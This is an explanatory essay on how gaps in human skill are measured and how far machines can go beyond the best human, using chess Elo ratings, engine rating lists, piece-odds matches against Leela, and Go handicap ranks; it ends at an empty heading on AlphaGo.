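# Human performance spreads and the headroom above human level

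## How skill gaps are measured, and what headroom means

People differ in skill at almost everything they do, and many of these differences have been measured. Chess players have ratings, runners have times, and scientists have counts of papers. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) use the same measures to compare machines with people. In chess, the best human player is far above a beginner, and the best program is above the best human player. If people's skill at a task varies widely, should we expect that a machine could go well beyond the best of them?

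The spread in skill between people is a different distance from headroom, which is how far performance can go above the best person. AI Impacts, a research group, argues in *The range of human intelligence* that the human range is wide compared with the space beneath it, but expressly leaves aside how far above human level performance can go. There is an intuitive case that a wide spread suggests some headroom. Human brains are very alike, so if small differences between them produce large differences in results, it would be odd for the best person alive to be exactly at the limit.

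### The terms

A *performance spread* is the gap between a stated lower level of human performance on a task and the best human performance. The *human range* runs from a beginner's performance to that of the best person on record. The *ceiling* is the best performance possible on the task, by anyone or anything, and *headroom* is the distance between the best human performance and that ceiling. *Crossing time* is the number of years machines took to go from the lower end of the human range to above the best human. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) gives a crossing time of about 49 years for chess.

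The spread in a skill among humans can be a poor guide to the headroom above them. Newcomers to tic-tac-toe lose to experienced players, but a little practice is enough to play perfectly, so the game has a spread and no headroom. In arithmetic, by contrast, a computer can be billions of times faster than both quick and slow human calculators, however much their speeds differ. The arithmetic example comes from Arbital's *Infrahuman, par-human, superhuman, efficient, optimal*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment.

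### Where the range begins

The upper end of the human range is usually easy to find because people keep records, but the lower end has to be chosen, and the choice greatly affects the size of the range. For chess, AI Impacts takes 800 rating points as the level of a beginner and 2882, the highest rating any person has reached, as the top, which gives a range of 2082 points. The same page cites a rating of 1500 for the average player and 2200 for a professional. The range is 1382 points if it starts at the average player and 682 if it starts at the professional, which is about a third of the range from a beginner.

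Someone who has never played chess has no rating, and estimates of a beginner's rating vary. *Giraffe* (Lai, 2015), a thesis on a self-taught chess program, puts a beginner who knows the rules at about 1000, 200 points above the figure AI Impacts uses. In March 2024 the International Chess Federation (FIDE) raised the lowest rating it publishes from 1000 to 1400. It also gave every player below 2000 a one-off increase of 40% of the gap between their rating and 2000, so a player on 1000 went to 1400. These changes reduced the official range, measured from the floor to the record, from 1882 points to 1482.

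The same is true of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures used to test image-recognition programs. The program or person gets five guesses at what each picture shows. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (AI Impacts, 2020) tested five untrained people, whose error rates ranged from 11% to 26%, with a median of 19%. The best trained annotator on record had an error rate of 5.1%. AI Impacts dates the crossing from 2012, when a program first beat the untrained median with an error rate of 15.3%, to 2015. If it had set the lower end at the best untrained person's 11%, the 2012 program would have fallen short and the crossing would have taken less than three years. Both versions are weakly supported, because they rely on only five volunteers, who had no time limit.

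The lower end of a skill range depends on who is counted. AI Impacts points out that on most tasks human performance reaches all the way to the bottom, because some people are too incapacitated to do the task at all. Comparisons of scientists or programmers, however, usually count only people already in the profession. So a tenfold gap between scientists and a 2000-point gap between chess players do not start from the same kind of person. They are also in different units.

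### Elo ratings

An *Elo rating*, named after the physicist and chess master Arpad Elo, is a number whose difference between two players predicts the share of points each will score. A win counts as one point, a draw as half a point and a loss as nothing. If one player's rating is higher than the opponent's by d points, that player's expected score per game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

For a gap of 200 points, the exponent is −0.5, and 10^(−0.5) is about 0.316, so the expected score is 1/1.316, or 76%. At 400 points, the exponent is −1 and the score is 1/1.1, or 91%. At 761 points, the exponent is about −1.9 and the score is 1/1.0125, or 98.8%.

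After each game, a player's rating moves by K × (actual score − expected score), where the constant K sets how fast ratings change. With K at 20, beating an equally rated opponent adds 10 points, while beating someone rated 200 points lower adds only about 5, because the stronger player's expected score was already about 0.76 out of 1.

Rearranging the formula shows what a rating gap means. The ratio of the stronger player's expected score to the weaker player's is 10^(d/400), so each additional 400 points multiplies the odds by ten. The official tables of FIDE (2023) follow a slightly different curve, and the two part company at the far end:

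| Rating gap | Expected score (formula) | Odds | Expected score in FIDE's table |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 76% | 3.2 to 1 | 76% |
| 400 | 91% | 10 to 1 | 92% |
| 761 | 98.8% | 80 to 1 | 100% |

Only the difference between ratings enters the formula. Ben-Moshe and Genesove (2026) explain in *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes* that a player rated 2400 has the same expected score against one rated 2200 as a player rated 1800 has against one rated 1600. Equal gaps mean equal expected scores, but not necessarily equal differences in usefulness. If judges rated programmers by choosing which of two programs they prefer, a 200-point gap would mean that they prefer the stronger programmer's work about three times in four. It would not show whether the better program saves its users a minute a year or keeps a company in business. The formula also does not determine the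 mix of wins, draws and losses. An expected score of 76% could be 76 wins and 24 losses in a hundred games, or 52 wins and 48 draws.

The odds for large rating gaps are also estimated indirectly. Taken at face value, the 2082 points between a beginner and the record correspond to odds of about 160,000 to 1. That figure comes from a chain of players in between, each of whom has played others not too far above and below, and it assumes that the formula is right at every link. The formula is only roughly right. An analysis in ChessBase's *The Elo rating system* found 836 games in which the gap was exactly 400 points. The favourites scored 88.2% in them, which is odds of about 7.5 to 1, while the formula predicts 10 to 1. If the same shortfall held over five such steps, the odds across 2000 points would be roughly 23,000 to 1 instead of 100,000 to 1.

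When one player wins every game, the results don't show how large the skill gap is. FIDE calls the rating gap in such cases "necessarily indeterminate" and uses 800 points by convention. ChessBase's *Why FIDE dropped the 400 point rule* gives the example of a grandmaster who plays someone 750 points weaker. FIDE's table puts the grandmaster's expected score at exactly 100%, so a win leaves the grandmaster's rating unchanged. A program that wins every game against the best human could be a little more than 800 points ahead or several thousand, and further wins would not show which. Measuring the headroom then requires intermediate opponents or a *handicap*, meaning material, stones or time that the stronger player gives up to make the contest even.

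Ratings are comparable only within a pool of players who meet each other, either directly or through intermediate opponents. Chess programs and people mostly play in separate pools, and Lai notes that there were too few games between computers and humans with official ratings to establish how the two pools line up. The difference between a person's rating on one list and a program's rating on another is therefore only as reliable as the method used to link the lists.

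Ratings also don't show whether everyone is getting better. Ben-Moshe and Genesove studied 3.9 million tournament games played between 2015 and 2023, a period in which much stronger chess programs became freely available for practice. The distribution of ratings hardly changed, but the share of draws, which are more common between stronger players, rose from about 24% to 28%. Judging by draws, a player rated 2000 after the pandemic resembled one rated 2144 before it, and a player rated 1700 resembled one rated 1906. The 300-point gap between those two players would have been 238 points on the old scale. This evidence is indirect because the study had the results of the games but not the moves, though the pattern held when the same two people played again with the same colours. Elo ratings can therefore stay flat while all players improve, and they can misstate the spread in skill when weaker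 players improve more.

### Ratios of output

In many fields it is more natural to say that one person produces ten times what another does. The psychologist Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, explained that such ratios make sense only on a scale with a true zero, a point at which there is none of the thing being measured. Lengths, durations and counts have a true zero. The Celsius scale does not, so an object at 60 degrees is not twice as hot as one at 30, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* notes. Elo ratings also have an arbitrary zero, so a player rated 2800 is not twice as good as one rated 1400. Adding 1000 points to every rating would change the ratio between the two players' ratings without changing any predictions.

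Papers, sales and seconds can be compared as ratios, but someone with zero output may still have some skill. AI Impacts reports that in one year of the Putnam, a mathematics competition for university students, a third of the entrants scored zero while someone scored 100. The ratio between the top score and the bottom third's is undefined. Those entrants plainly knew some mathematics, but the problems were too hard to measure it.

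The ratio also depends on what one chooses to count. On ImageNet, the trained annotator got 94.9% of images right and the median untrained person 81%, which makes the annotator about 1.2 times as good. Measured by errors, 5.1% against 19%, the annotator is 3.7 times as good. Both ratios are legitimate, but the headroom differs between the two measures. Accuracy can rise by a factor of barely 1.05 before it reaches 100%, while errors could in principle fall by any factor. The ratio varies even within running. AI Impacts puts the fastest people at about twice the speed of mediocre runners over 100 metres and four times over a mile. Since no single multiple describes the gap between the best runners and the rest, it would be surprising if one did for programmers or scientists.

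### Standard deviations and ranks

A *standard deviation* (SD) measures how widely a group's values are spread. In a bell curve, about two thirds of the group lie within one SD of the average. Stating a person's distance from the average in SDs makes very different tasks look comparable. For example, a programmer and a violinist can each be three SDs above the average for their peers.

The size of an SD depends on the group being measured, though. In Ben-Moshe and Genesove's games from before the pandemic, which include only players rated 1500 or more, the average rating was 1969 and the SD was 266. The record of 2882 is 3.4 SDs above that average. Among pairs of players who met both before and after the pandemic, the average was 2027 and the SD was 289, which puts the same record only 3.0 SDs above average. Including beginners would change both the average and the SD again. And where results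 are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that a few cases account for a large share of the total, the SD depends strongly on whether the sample includes those cases.

SDs also assume that the steps of the underlying scale are equal. Stevens warned that when a scale records only order, averages and SDs are wrong to the extent that the steps differ in size. He thought most scales psychologists used were of this kind, but he did not want to ban calculating these statistics, because doing so often led to useful results. That seems reasonable within the range where there are people to check against. But some forecasts of AI progress count SDs beyond the best human, where there are no people to show what difference one more SD would make.

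Rank within a profession makes the weakest assumptions, because it requires only that we can say who is better than whom. It therefore doesn't measure how much better they are. By Lai's figures, a chess rating of 2400 put a player in about the top 2.2% of officially rated tournament players in 2015, and 2500, the grandmaster threshold, in about the top 0.68%. That top 0.68% included everyone from an ordinary grandmaster to the world champion, who was 353 points above the threshold, enough for an expected score of 88% against a player rated 2500. Rank also can't measure how far a machine has passed the best human, because the machine is first whether its lead is tiny or larger than the gap between the champion and a novice.

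### Par-human, superhuman and optimal

Everyday talk of "human-level" machines runs several different achievements together. Arbital separates them by comparing a machine with stated people on a stated task.

A *par-human* machine sometimes wins and sometimes loses. Arbital's example is a chess program on a home computer in 1991, playing a strong amateur. The label depends on the opponent, since the same computer would have been hopeless against a world champion. A *superhuman* machine always wins, as chess programs did by 2006. An *optimal* machine plays perfectly, so no possible player could do better. Computers reached that point in checkers in 2007.

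Optimal play in tic-tac-toe is merely par-human, since people manage it too, so these three categories do not form a ranking with optimal at the top. Arbital reserves the label "strongly superhuman" for machines that are far beyond people, either because they perform orders of magnitude better or because they win in ways that people do not understand. The first kind is possible only where the ceiling is far above human level. A strongly superhuman machine need not be optimal, since it can shock masters with its play and still make occasional moves that they can see are wrong.

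Winning every time is thus compatible with almost any amount of headroom. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* (2026) notes that if the best human chess players were 99% of the way to perfect play and programs 99.9%, the programs might still win every game. Learning about the ceiling requires studying the task itself and defining exactly what counts as doing well, because the ceiling for never losing differs from the ceiling for winning as often as possible against particular opponents. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) treats perfect play as the end of progress in checkers, but adds that a program could still improve at beating imperfect opponents. A perfect player never loses from a position that can be held, but some of the moves that hold it give a weak opponent more chances to go wrong, and a program that picked those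 moves would score more points against ordinary people.

The top of a scoring scale may be higher than anyone can reach. Astral Codex Ten considers a scale for forecasters of world events on which professionals score about 35, the strongest human team 40 to 50, and a perfect forecaster 100. Nobody can reach 100, because some events are unpredictable even in principle. The post guesses where the real ceiling lies by using performance gaps seen elsewhere. If the best possible AI beat the best humans by as much as prediction markets beat simple statistical models, it would score 56. If it beat the strongest team by as much as that team beat earlier professionals, it would score 65. A third estimate, based on the handicaps that chess programs can give to top players, is 85. Against a human best of 50, the headroom is then 6, 15 or 35 points. The middle estimate is the most direct inference from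 human spreads to headroom. It assumes that the limit lies one more step of the same size above the best people, which the spread alone cannot establish.

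## Chess: ratings, piece odds and the limit set by draws

Chess has the best records of any skill in which machines have overtaken people. Human ratings are based on millions of tournament games, and volunteers keep extending the scale upwards by playing programs against each other. Our World in Data's *Chess ability of the best computers* puts an intermediate player at 1700, between a novice's 800 and the human record of 2882. *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*, by the computer scientist Kenneth Regan, gives 2200 as the usual threshold for a master and 2400 for an international master, and counts only 11 players who had ever reached 2800.

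| Player | Rating | Points above the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| Novice | 800 | |
| Intermediate player | 1700 | 900 |
| Master | 2200 | 500 |
| International master | 2400 | 200 |
| Grandmaster | 2500 | 100 |
| Human record (Magnus Carlsen, 2014) | 2882 | 382 |
| Stockfish (November 2026) | about 3650 | about 770 |

Stockfish is a free chess program, or engine, that has won every main event of the Top Chess Engine Championship since 2020. The 3650 rating comes from CCRL, a volunteer group that tests engines and publishes rating lists. Another list, Computer Chess Index (2026), gave the previous version of Stockfish a rating of 3665 in March.

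Taking ratings at face value, the gap between the human record and Stockfish is a little over a third of the 2082 points between a novice and the record, but larger than the 682 points between a master and the record. In a hundred games, a master would expect to score about two points against Carlsen at his peak, and Carlsen at his peak would expect to score about one point against Stockfish.

### Why the two rating pools do not join

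That comparison treats 2882 and 3650 as points on one scale, although people and engines mostly play in separate pools. Regan counts at most a few hundred games in all the notable matches between people and machines under tournament conditions over 40 years. According to AI Impacts, Swedish testers calibrated their rating list with games against people in 2000, six years before Rybka became the first program on it to pass the highest human rating. Today's engine ratings are connected to those games only through a long series of older programs, and an error at any step shifts all later ratings.

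An engine's rating also differs from list to list. *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) rates Stockfish 18 at 4093 in Fischer random chess, which shuffles the pieces on the back row, and at 3829 in Chess324, a milder shuffle. The same volunteers produced both ratings, so 4093 shows only where Stockfish stands relative to the other programs on that list, 8 points behind the leader and 425 ahead of the program in 55th place.

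The gap of 770 points could therefore be wrong by a hundred points or more. Stockfish is undoubtedly stronger than any human, though, since its developers say it beats any human even on old or cheap hardware.

### Why draws put a top on the scale

Nearly everyone who has studied the question believes chess is a draw with best play, although nobody has proved it. If they are right, a good enough player can always avoid losing, so no opponent can average more than half a point per game against that player. Ratings depend only on scores, so they can't measure any understanding beyond that level.

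Regan turned this into a bound. Suppose that a program can draw a share d of its games against any opponent whatever and loses the rest. It then scores d/2 per game, and the Elo formula gives the largest possible gap between this program and a perfect player:

largest gap = 400 × log₁₀((1 − d/2) / (d/2))

| Share of games the weaker side can draw | Largest possible rating gap |
|---|---|
| 2% | 798 |
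| 10% | 512 |
| 50% | 191 |
| 73% | 96 |
| 92% | 28 |

If Stockfish at 3650 could draw half its games against a perfect player, the perfect player's rating would be at most about 3840. This bound is useful only when the weaker side is strong. Even a player who picks moves at random has a tiny chance of finishing a game without a losing mistake. If a game lasts 40 moves and each move offers 35 choices, only one of them safe, the formula caps the gap between random and perfect play at just under 25,000 points.

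Nobody knows how often Stockfish would draw with a perfect player, because none exists, but there is plenty of data on how often the best engines draw with each other. Schröder's *Diary STC rating list* reports 27,000 fast games between a January 2026 build of Stockfish and strong rivals. Stockfish won 8,937, drew 16,705 (62%) and lost 1,358, a lead of about 100 rating points. SCCT (2026), an enthusiast's testing site, recorded 73% draws in a tournament made up mainly of Stockfish versions from the previous six years. In another tournament, among close relatives of Stockfish, 92% of games were drawn, and the site remarks that a lower figure would require much weaker engines or different openings.

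Extra thinking time narrows the rating gap between engines. Computer Chess Index tests Stockfish versions at several speeds. When each side has 8 seconds for the game plus a fraction of a second per move, version 18 is 227 points ahead of version 12, which came out in 2020. The lead falls to 139 points with a minute each and 135 with about two and a half minutes, probably because the older version, given more time, also finds the moves it needs to avoid losing.

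As a result, the same improvement can look large or negligible. Stockfish's developers credit version 18 with a gain of up to 46 points over version 17. The gain is 31, 10 or 27 points on Computer Chess Index, depending on the speed of play, and 3 points on SCCT, which is within the margin of error. The developers also count pairs of games, in which the two programs play the same opening once from each side. Version 18 won four times as many pairs as it lost, which clearly makes it the better player even if most pairs are level and the rating hardly moves. Version 19, released in September 2026, won more than three times as many pairs as it lost against version 18, for a gain of up to 44 points.

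The engines below the top are bunched too. *CEGT* (Werner, 2026), a list based on more than two million games, rates the fourth-placed engine at 3612 and the 128th at 3506. Gaia, in 128th place, had just gained 1,301 points over its previous version. The engines may be bunched because they are near a ceiling, but many also share methods and some share code, and copying would bunch their ratings even if they were far below it.

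### Estimates of a perfect player's rating

The most careful estimates come from the method in *Intrinsic Chess Ratings* (Regan and Haworth, 2011), which uses a strong engine to rate players by the quality of their moves and ignores game results. A professional might play only 50 games in a year, but those games contain about 1,500 real decisions, which make a much better sample. *Chess Signatures of Play* (2026) describes Regan's system as the de facto standard for catching cheats, and FIDE uses it, so it has been widely applied to human games.

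The engine first assigns a value, in pawns, to every reasonable move in a position. In the model, the player chooses the best move with probability p, and each other move with probability p raised to a power. The power is 1 for a move that is just as good, and it grows with the size of the mistake. Two numbers fitted to the player's games control how quickly it grows. Sensitivity reflects how well the player notices small differences between moves, and consistency reflects how reliably the player avoids large errors.

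*Intrinsic Ratings Compendium* (Regan, 2012) fitted the model's two numbers for players at each rating level. For example, in an equal position with only two legal moves, one of which loses about two thirds of a pawn, the model predicts that players rated 2700 will make the mistake about 14% of the time and players rated 1600 about 24% of the time.

Regan then calculated the average error that players of each strength would make on one fixed set of positions from world championship games. The errors are in pawns, scaled down in positions where one side is already well ahead. They came to 0.088 per move for players rated 2200 and 0.057 for players rated 2700. The levels in between fall close to a straight line:

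rating = 3571 − 15,413 × average error

A perfect player's average error is zero, which gives a rating of 3571. Regan also uses draws to check this limit. If a 2800 player such as the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik can draw one game in fifty against any opponent, the table above implies that nobody can be rated more than 798 points higher, which puts the limit at 3598.

The two figures agree, but neither is very reliable. The line was fitted to players rated between 2200 and 2700, then extrapolated almost 900 points further, where there are no players to check it against. Regan also thinks that Rybka 3, the engine used to judge play for these numbers, probably stops being able to tell players apart somewhere below 3100. The figure of one draw in fifty for Kramnik is a guess. Stockfish's current rating is already higher than both estimates. No program can play better than perfectly,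 so either the estimates are too low or the human and engine rating scales don't match.

*A Strange Horizon* (Regan, 2019) ran into the same problem with far more data, over 10.6 million moves. A straight line fitted to the average errors put perfect play below 3300, although engines at the time had ratings above 3400. A curve put it at about 3500. But the data depart from a straight line among the weakest players, and FIDE's later increase in ratings below 2000 would largely remove that departure. The choice between 3300 and 3500 for a perfect player therefore depends partly on how FIDE rated near-beginners, which is a weak basis for extrapolation.

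Regan's other measure, the share of moves on which a player agrees with the engine, reaches its limit even sooner. Agreement rises from about 35% for novices to over 60% for world champions. But the top engines seldom agree with each other more than 75% of the time, so a player could be much better than any human and still disagree with the reference engine on one move in four. Extending the fitted curve to 100% agreement gives a rating of about 1950, which Regan calls ludicrous.

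Other estimates start from draws. Friedel (2026), in *Will Elo 4000 ever be exceeded?*, argues that nothing will ever pass about 4000, because a program of that strength could steer any game to a draw. The argument supports a ceiling of some kind, but Friedel offers no calculation for the number. If 4000 were right, Stockfish at 3650 would score only about 12 points in a hundred games against a perfect player, which means drawing fewer than a quarter of them. A reader who commented on the article had made a calculation around 2010, by extending the rise in engines' draw rates as they got stronger and had more time. That gave about 3800, which the reader would now lower to nearer 3700. (On CCRL's list for Fischer random chess several engines are already above 4000, which shows how little the bare number means.)

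The estimates based on draws are more trustworthy than those based on move quality, because they use games between the strongest players and don't have to extrapolate from human play. They suggest that perfect play is perhaps 50 to 200 rating points above today's engines. If so, engines have already closed most of the rating gap between the best human and perfect play.

### Playing without a piece

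Handicaps get around the problem of draws. At *knight odds*, the stronger side starts without one of its knights. Being a knight down is normally enough to lose, so the engine has to outplay its opponent by a wide margin to get back to an even position. The amount of material an engine can give up and still score 50% against people is a second measure of its lead over them.

Ordinary engines are not especially good at giving piece odds. They choose moves on the assumption that the opponent will find the best reply, which is little help in a lost position. The volunteers behind Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine built around a neural network, have therefore trained special versions. *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) describes how they started from a standard network and trained it further on games at knight odds. In these games, Leela gave the odds and played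 with "contempt", a setting that makes an engine treat its opponent as weaker and avoid simple positions. Its opponent was an engine that imitates strong human play, so the network learned which positions people tend to misplay.

A comment on *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* (Gillen, 2025) shows how different playing at piece odds is from ordinary chess. According to the commenter, the networks that imitate human play came from Maia, a project that predicts human moves, and Leela uses them only in training. When choosing a move, it still searches as though its opponent were strong. Until recently, searching more than about a thousand positions made it play worse, because it would find the refutations of its own best tricks. The developers have since changed the search, and *Search-contempt* (2025) describes one method that came out of this work.

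Before these networks, knight odds were too large a handicap for any engine against a grandmaster with reasonable time to think. Komodo Dragon, a leading commercial engine, had won 3 games, drawn 8 and lost 10 across three such matches. In 2024 the new Leela played grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman at 15 minutes each plus 10 seconds per move, and won 14 games, drew 2 and lost 2. The match was unofficial, and 18 games against one opponent is a small sample, but an increase in score from 33% to 83% is hard to explain by luck.

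Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* collects the online games that grandmasters in the world's top 50 played from February 2025 against Leela, which started without a rook, a larger handicap than a knight. Most were blitz games with three minutes per player plus two seconds per move. Leela won 39, drew 11 and lost 9 against opponents with an average rating of 2714. That is a performance rating of 2909, the rating at which a player would be expected to get this score against the same opponents. Leela therefore performed above the human record at this speed, even without a rook.

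These players chose when to play and when to stop, and nothing was at stake. The event in Jerusalem on 29 November 2025 was a stricter test. Nineteen players competed at a chess club for prize money, with 90 minutes each plus 30 seconds per move. Leela moved at blitz speed and played up to 12 games at once on a single graphics card.

| Odds given by Leela in Jerusalem | Games | Won | Drawn | Lost | Performance |
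|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rook, all opponents | 31 | 18 | 8 | 5 | 2321 |
| Rook, titled opponents only | 17 | 9 | 5 | 3 | 2417 |
| Knight | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | |
| Two knights | 5 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1743 |

The players who received rook odds were rated from 1900 to 2463, averaging 2166. Surprisingly, Leela did better against the stronger ones. According to Leela Chess Zero, the program assumes its opponent is strong enough to break even at the odds, so it accepts early draws by repetition when the opening has gone badly. Weaker players take those draws, while stronger players play on and often lose. One of the draws at two-knight odds came from a computer crash.

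The developers estimate from these games that a player rated about 2400 would break even at rook odds with this much time, and one rated about 2600 at knight odds. The second figure relies on just two games in Jerusalem, though one was a win against the top-rated player there. If that estimate is right, Carlsen at his peak would score over 80% at knight odds in slow chess. The machine's lead over the best human, measured in material, is then less than a knight in slow games and about a rook in blitz.

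The project has since offered larger odds. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026), by grandmaster Larry Kaufman, reports a public challenge in which Leela started without its queen and its opponent without a knight. Kaufman offered $300 to the first titled player to come out ahead over 30 consecutive games within 16 hours. At first each side had three minutes, or an equivalent mix of time and increment, and after 300 games Leela was scoring over 86% against strong opponents. Kaufman then allowed an extra second per move. Players made more than 400 further attempts at that speed before grandmaster Jeffery Xiong took the prize by 20 points to 14. International master Felix Xie had the next best result, losing by 25 to 32. Leela performed at about 2580 on FIDE's blitz scale at the slower speed, and over a hundred points higher at the faster ones.

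A challenge at double-knight odds opened on 21 March 2026, with three minutes for each side and no extra time per move. Kaufman thought this handicap was slightly larger than queen for knight and expected that only a player of about 2700 strength would probably win. The international master Kacper Drozdowski had already beaten the program convincingly in test games with an extra second per move.

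### Speed as part of the machine's lead

At rook odds, Leela performed at 2909 in blitz and 2321 in Jerusalem, almost 600 points lower. Leela moved quickly in both cases, so it did worse in Jerusalem mainly because its opponents had more time to think. Over a 40-move game, blitz at three minutes plus two seconds per move gives a player a little over four minutes. The Jerusalem players had 110 minutes, roughly 25 times as much.

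Leela Chess Zero notes that the gap between blitz and slow chess is usually estimated at about 500 points, and suggests that playing at odds widens it. The evidence for the extra 100 points is weak. The two sets of opponents were very different, and 12 of the 17 people who played at rook odds in Jerusalem were aged 12 to 23, when ratings often lag behind real strength. If the field was 100 points stronger than its ratings, Leela's performance rises by 100 and the gap falls below 500. Counting only the titled opponents gives a gap of 492. It seems safer to say that people gain about 500 to 600 points from the longer game, or 105 to 125 points each time their thinking time doubles.

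How far a machine surpasses the best human depends on how much time each has. Much of the machine's advantage at blitz exists because people cannot check their ideas in four minutes. Giving the machine less time also reduces its advantage. When Stockfish 11 came out in 2020, its developers estimated that it would be on a par with the human champion if it had a thousandth of the champion's time, which is about seven seconds for a whole game against the 110 minutes above. Nobody has tested that estimate in a match.

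### What odds games measure

A position a rook down is lost against good play, so Leela can score from it only if its opponent makes a mistake. The results therefore depend on human error as well as machine skill. In the Jerusalem games, a few errors were enough to lose. The games were played on the website Lichess, and on its accuracy scale nobody beat Leela at rook odds with less than 97%, while some players lost with 90 to 92%. The losing moves were rarely obvious blunders. Leela kept the position complicated until the human, short of time or overwhelmed, missed something.

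People can fail to win won positions even against opponents with no special talent for setting traps. In 1978 Ken Thompson, who built the chess machine Belle, challenged grandmaster Walter Browne to win the four-piece endgame of king and queen against king and rook. Thompson had a complete table of perfect play for this endgame, which showed that the side with the queen could always capture the rook within 31 moves. The rules allowed 50. According to Regan, Browne failed on his first attempt, studied the endgame, and captured the rook on move 50 of his second.

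Regan compared how well players of different strengths scored from positions that Stockfish valued equally. Players rated in the 1600s needed an advantage about 1.6 times as large as players rated in the 2600s did to expect the same result. So the amount of material an engine can give away depends a good deal on how strong its opponent is.

This makes it hard to estimate headroom from the handicap. As in checkers, perfect play does not necessarily score the most points against fallible people, and in odds games the difference can be large. Suppose a player had a complete table of chess that showed only whether each position is won, drawn or lost. A rook down, it would see that every move loses and have no reason to prefer one to another, so it might do worse than Leela against a grandmaster. The ceiling for odds games therefore depends on what mistakes people make.

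Engines also keep improving against people at piece odds, even though their ordinary ratings have nearly stopped rising. The commenter on Gillen's post put the gain at odds at hundreds of rating points in about a year, while new versions of Stockfish gain a few dozen at most. Gillen thinks there is moderate room left and suggests studying a particular opponent's past games and aiming for that person's typical mistakes, which the developers have not tried.

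Human opponents can also improve with practice. Xiong had a losing record on the first day of the queen-for-knight challenge, and credited the eventual win partly to practice in very fast games against Leela at full queen odds. A player with a blitz rating of about 2470 told Gillen that they lost their first couple of games to the queen-odds version, slowly worked out how to play against it, and were scoring over 50% after about 70 games. If strong players trained seriously against these programs, they would presumably need smaller odds to break even.

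By December 2025 the Leela odds programs had played just over a million games online, nearly 700,000 of them at queen odds. Gillen, who plotted a large sample by handicap, speed and human rating, gives other reasons why these results probably overstate Leela's strength. People who start to win tend to stop or switch to harder odds, while people who lose keep trying. Many also copy Leela's fast pace and play worse than they normally would. Gillen guesses that these effects inflate the program's estimated ratings by a couple of hundred points. Records of people giving each other the same odds would make the data easier to interpret, but Gillen found none.

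At some point the handicap becomes too large for any amount of skill to overcome. A commenter on Gillen's post who had played perhaps 15 ordinary games of chess in their life beat Leela without its bishops and knights, after several losses and a stalemate. They said that once most of Leela's remaining pieces were gone, it had so few possible moves that they could check each one for danger before moving.

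## Go: handicap stones, superhuman programs and their blind spots

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a board of 19 by 19 lines, and whoever surrounds more territory wins. A player captures a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. Draws are rare because White usually gets a few points plus a half for moving second, so draws don't limit ratings in Go as they do in chess. Go's handicap system also gives a second measure of skill.

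### Ranks and stones

Amateur ranks run from about 30 kyu for a complete beginner up to 1 kyu, then from 1 dan to about 7 dan. Each rank is worth one handicap stone. A 3-kyu player facing a 1-dan player, three ranks higher, places three black stones on the board before White's first move, and each side should then win about half the games. For a gap of one rank, the weaker player moves first and White gets no compensation. Handicaps rarely exceed nine stones, so the 26-rank gap between 20 kyu and 7 dan is measured through a chain of intermediate players, much like a large gap in Elo ratings.

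Professionals have their own scale, from 1 to 9 dan, with much smaller steps. *Professional Go handicaps* equates about three professional ranks with one stone, so the whole scale traditionally covers less than three stones. It has narrowed further in modern times.

A handicap stone makes more difference between strong players than between weak ones. *Depth, balancing, and limits of the Elo model* (Cauwet, Teytaud and colleagues, 2015) reports an analysis of European ratings by a player named Ravera, who calculated how many ranks apart two players must be for the stronger to win 75% of their games without a handicap. The last column is calculated from the 191-point Elo difference that corresponds to a 75% score.

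| Level of the players | Ranks needed for a 75% score | Elo points per rank |
|---|---|---|
| 20 kyu to 6 kyu | 4 | 48 |
| 5 kyu to 3 kyu | 3 | 64 |
| 2 kyu to 3 dan | 2 | 95 |
| 4 dan to 6 dan | 1 | 191 |

This is probably because strong players make smaller mistakes than weak players, and smaller mistakes are less likely to erase a one-stone advantage before the game ends.

### How many levels of skill a game has

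People often call Go a much deeper game than chess. Some have tried to measure a game's depth by counting the steps in skill from the world champion down to a beginner, where each step is a gap at which the stronger player wins 75% of the time.

László Mérő counted this way in a 1990 book. Regan's *The New Chess World Champion* (2014) gives Mérő's results as 11 steps for chess, 14 for shogi (Japanese chess) and 25 for Go, based on Regan's memory of an old online discussion. The games writer Bill Robertie got 14 for chess and 40 for Go in The Gammon Press' *Comparing Games of Skill and Chance* (2014). The chess counts differ partly because Robertie starts from a complete beginner rated zero, while Regan's reconstruction of Mérő's count starts at 600.

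The figures for Go have much weaker support. Robertie admits he has no real experience of the game. Mérő's 25 is close to the number of amateur ranks, so someone may have treated every rank as a 75% step. By Ravera's figures, a rank is a 75% step only among strong amateurs. Ravera's chain has 13 classes of player from 20 kyu to the top professionals, or 12 steps, and starting from 30 kyu might add two or three more. Chess has about 11 steps of the same size between AI Impacts' beginner rating of 800 and the human record. On these data, Go has somewhat more levels of skill than chess, but far from two or three times as many.

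Some comparisons also mix step sizes. Cauwet and colleagues define a step of depth as a 60% win rate instead of 75%, so each step is only 70 Elo points. They convert Ravera's 13 classes into about 35 levels and settle on a depth of 40 for Go, compared with 16 for chess. But the chess range from 800 to the record Elo rating contains about 30 steps of 70 points, so the 16 seems to be based on larger steps.

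A deeper problem with the method is that a game's number of levels can change even when the skill it requires does not. *Fixing the arbitrariness of game depth* illustrates this with two invented games. In the first, whoever wins more of ten chess games wins the match. In the second, chance often decides the winner before any chess is played. Both require exactly the same skill as chess, but the first has more levels than chess and the second has fewer. Even short matches have a large effect. A player with a 64% chance of winning each game wins a best-of-three match about 70% of the time, which turns a rating gap of 100 points into one of about 150.

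The number of levels also depends on which players are included. Cauwet and colleagues imagine Go programs that each use their first stones to write a number on the board, and resign if the opponent's number is lower. Each program beats all those with higher numbers, so the game gains an astronomical number of levels, although none of the programs can play Go. Depth is therefore a rough description of the people who play a game and a poor guide to how much better than them a player could be.

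### The ratings of AlphaGo

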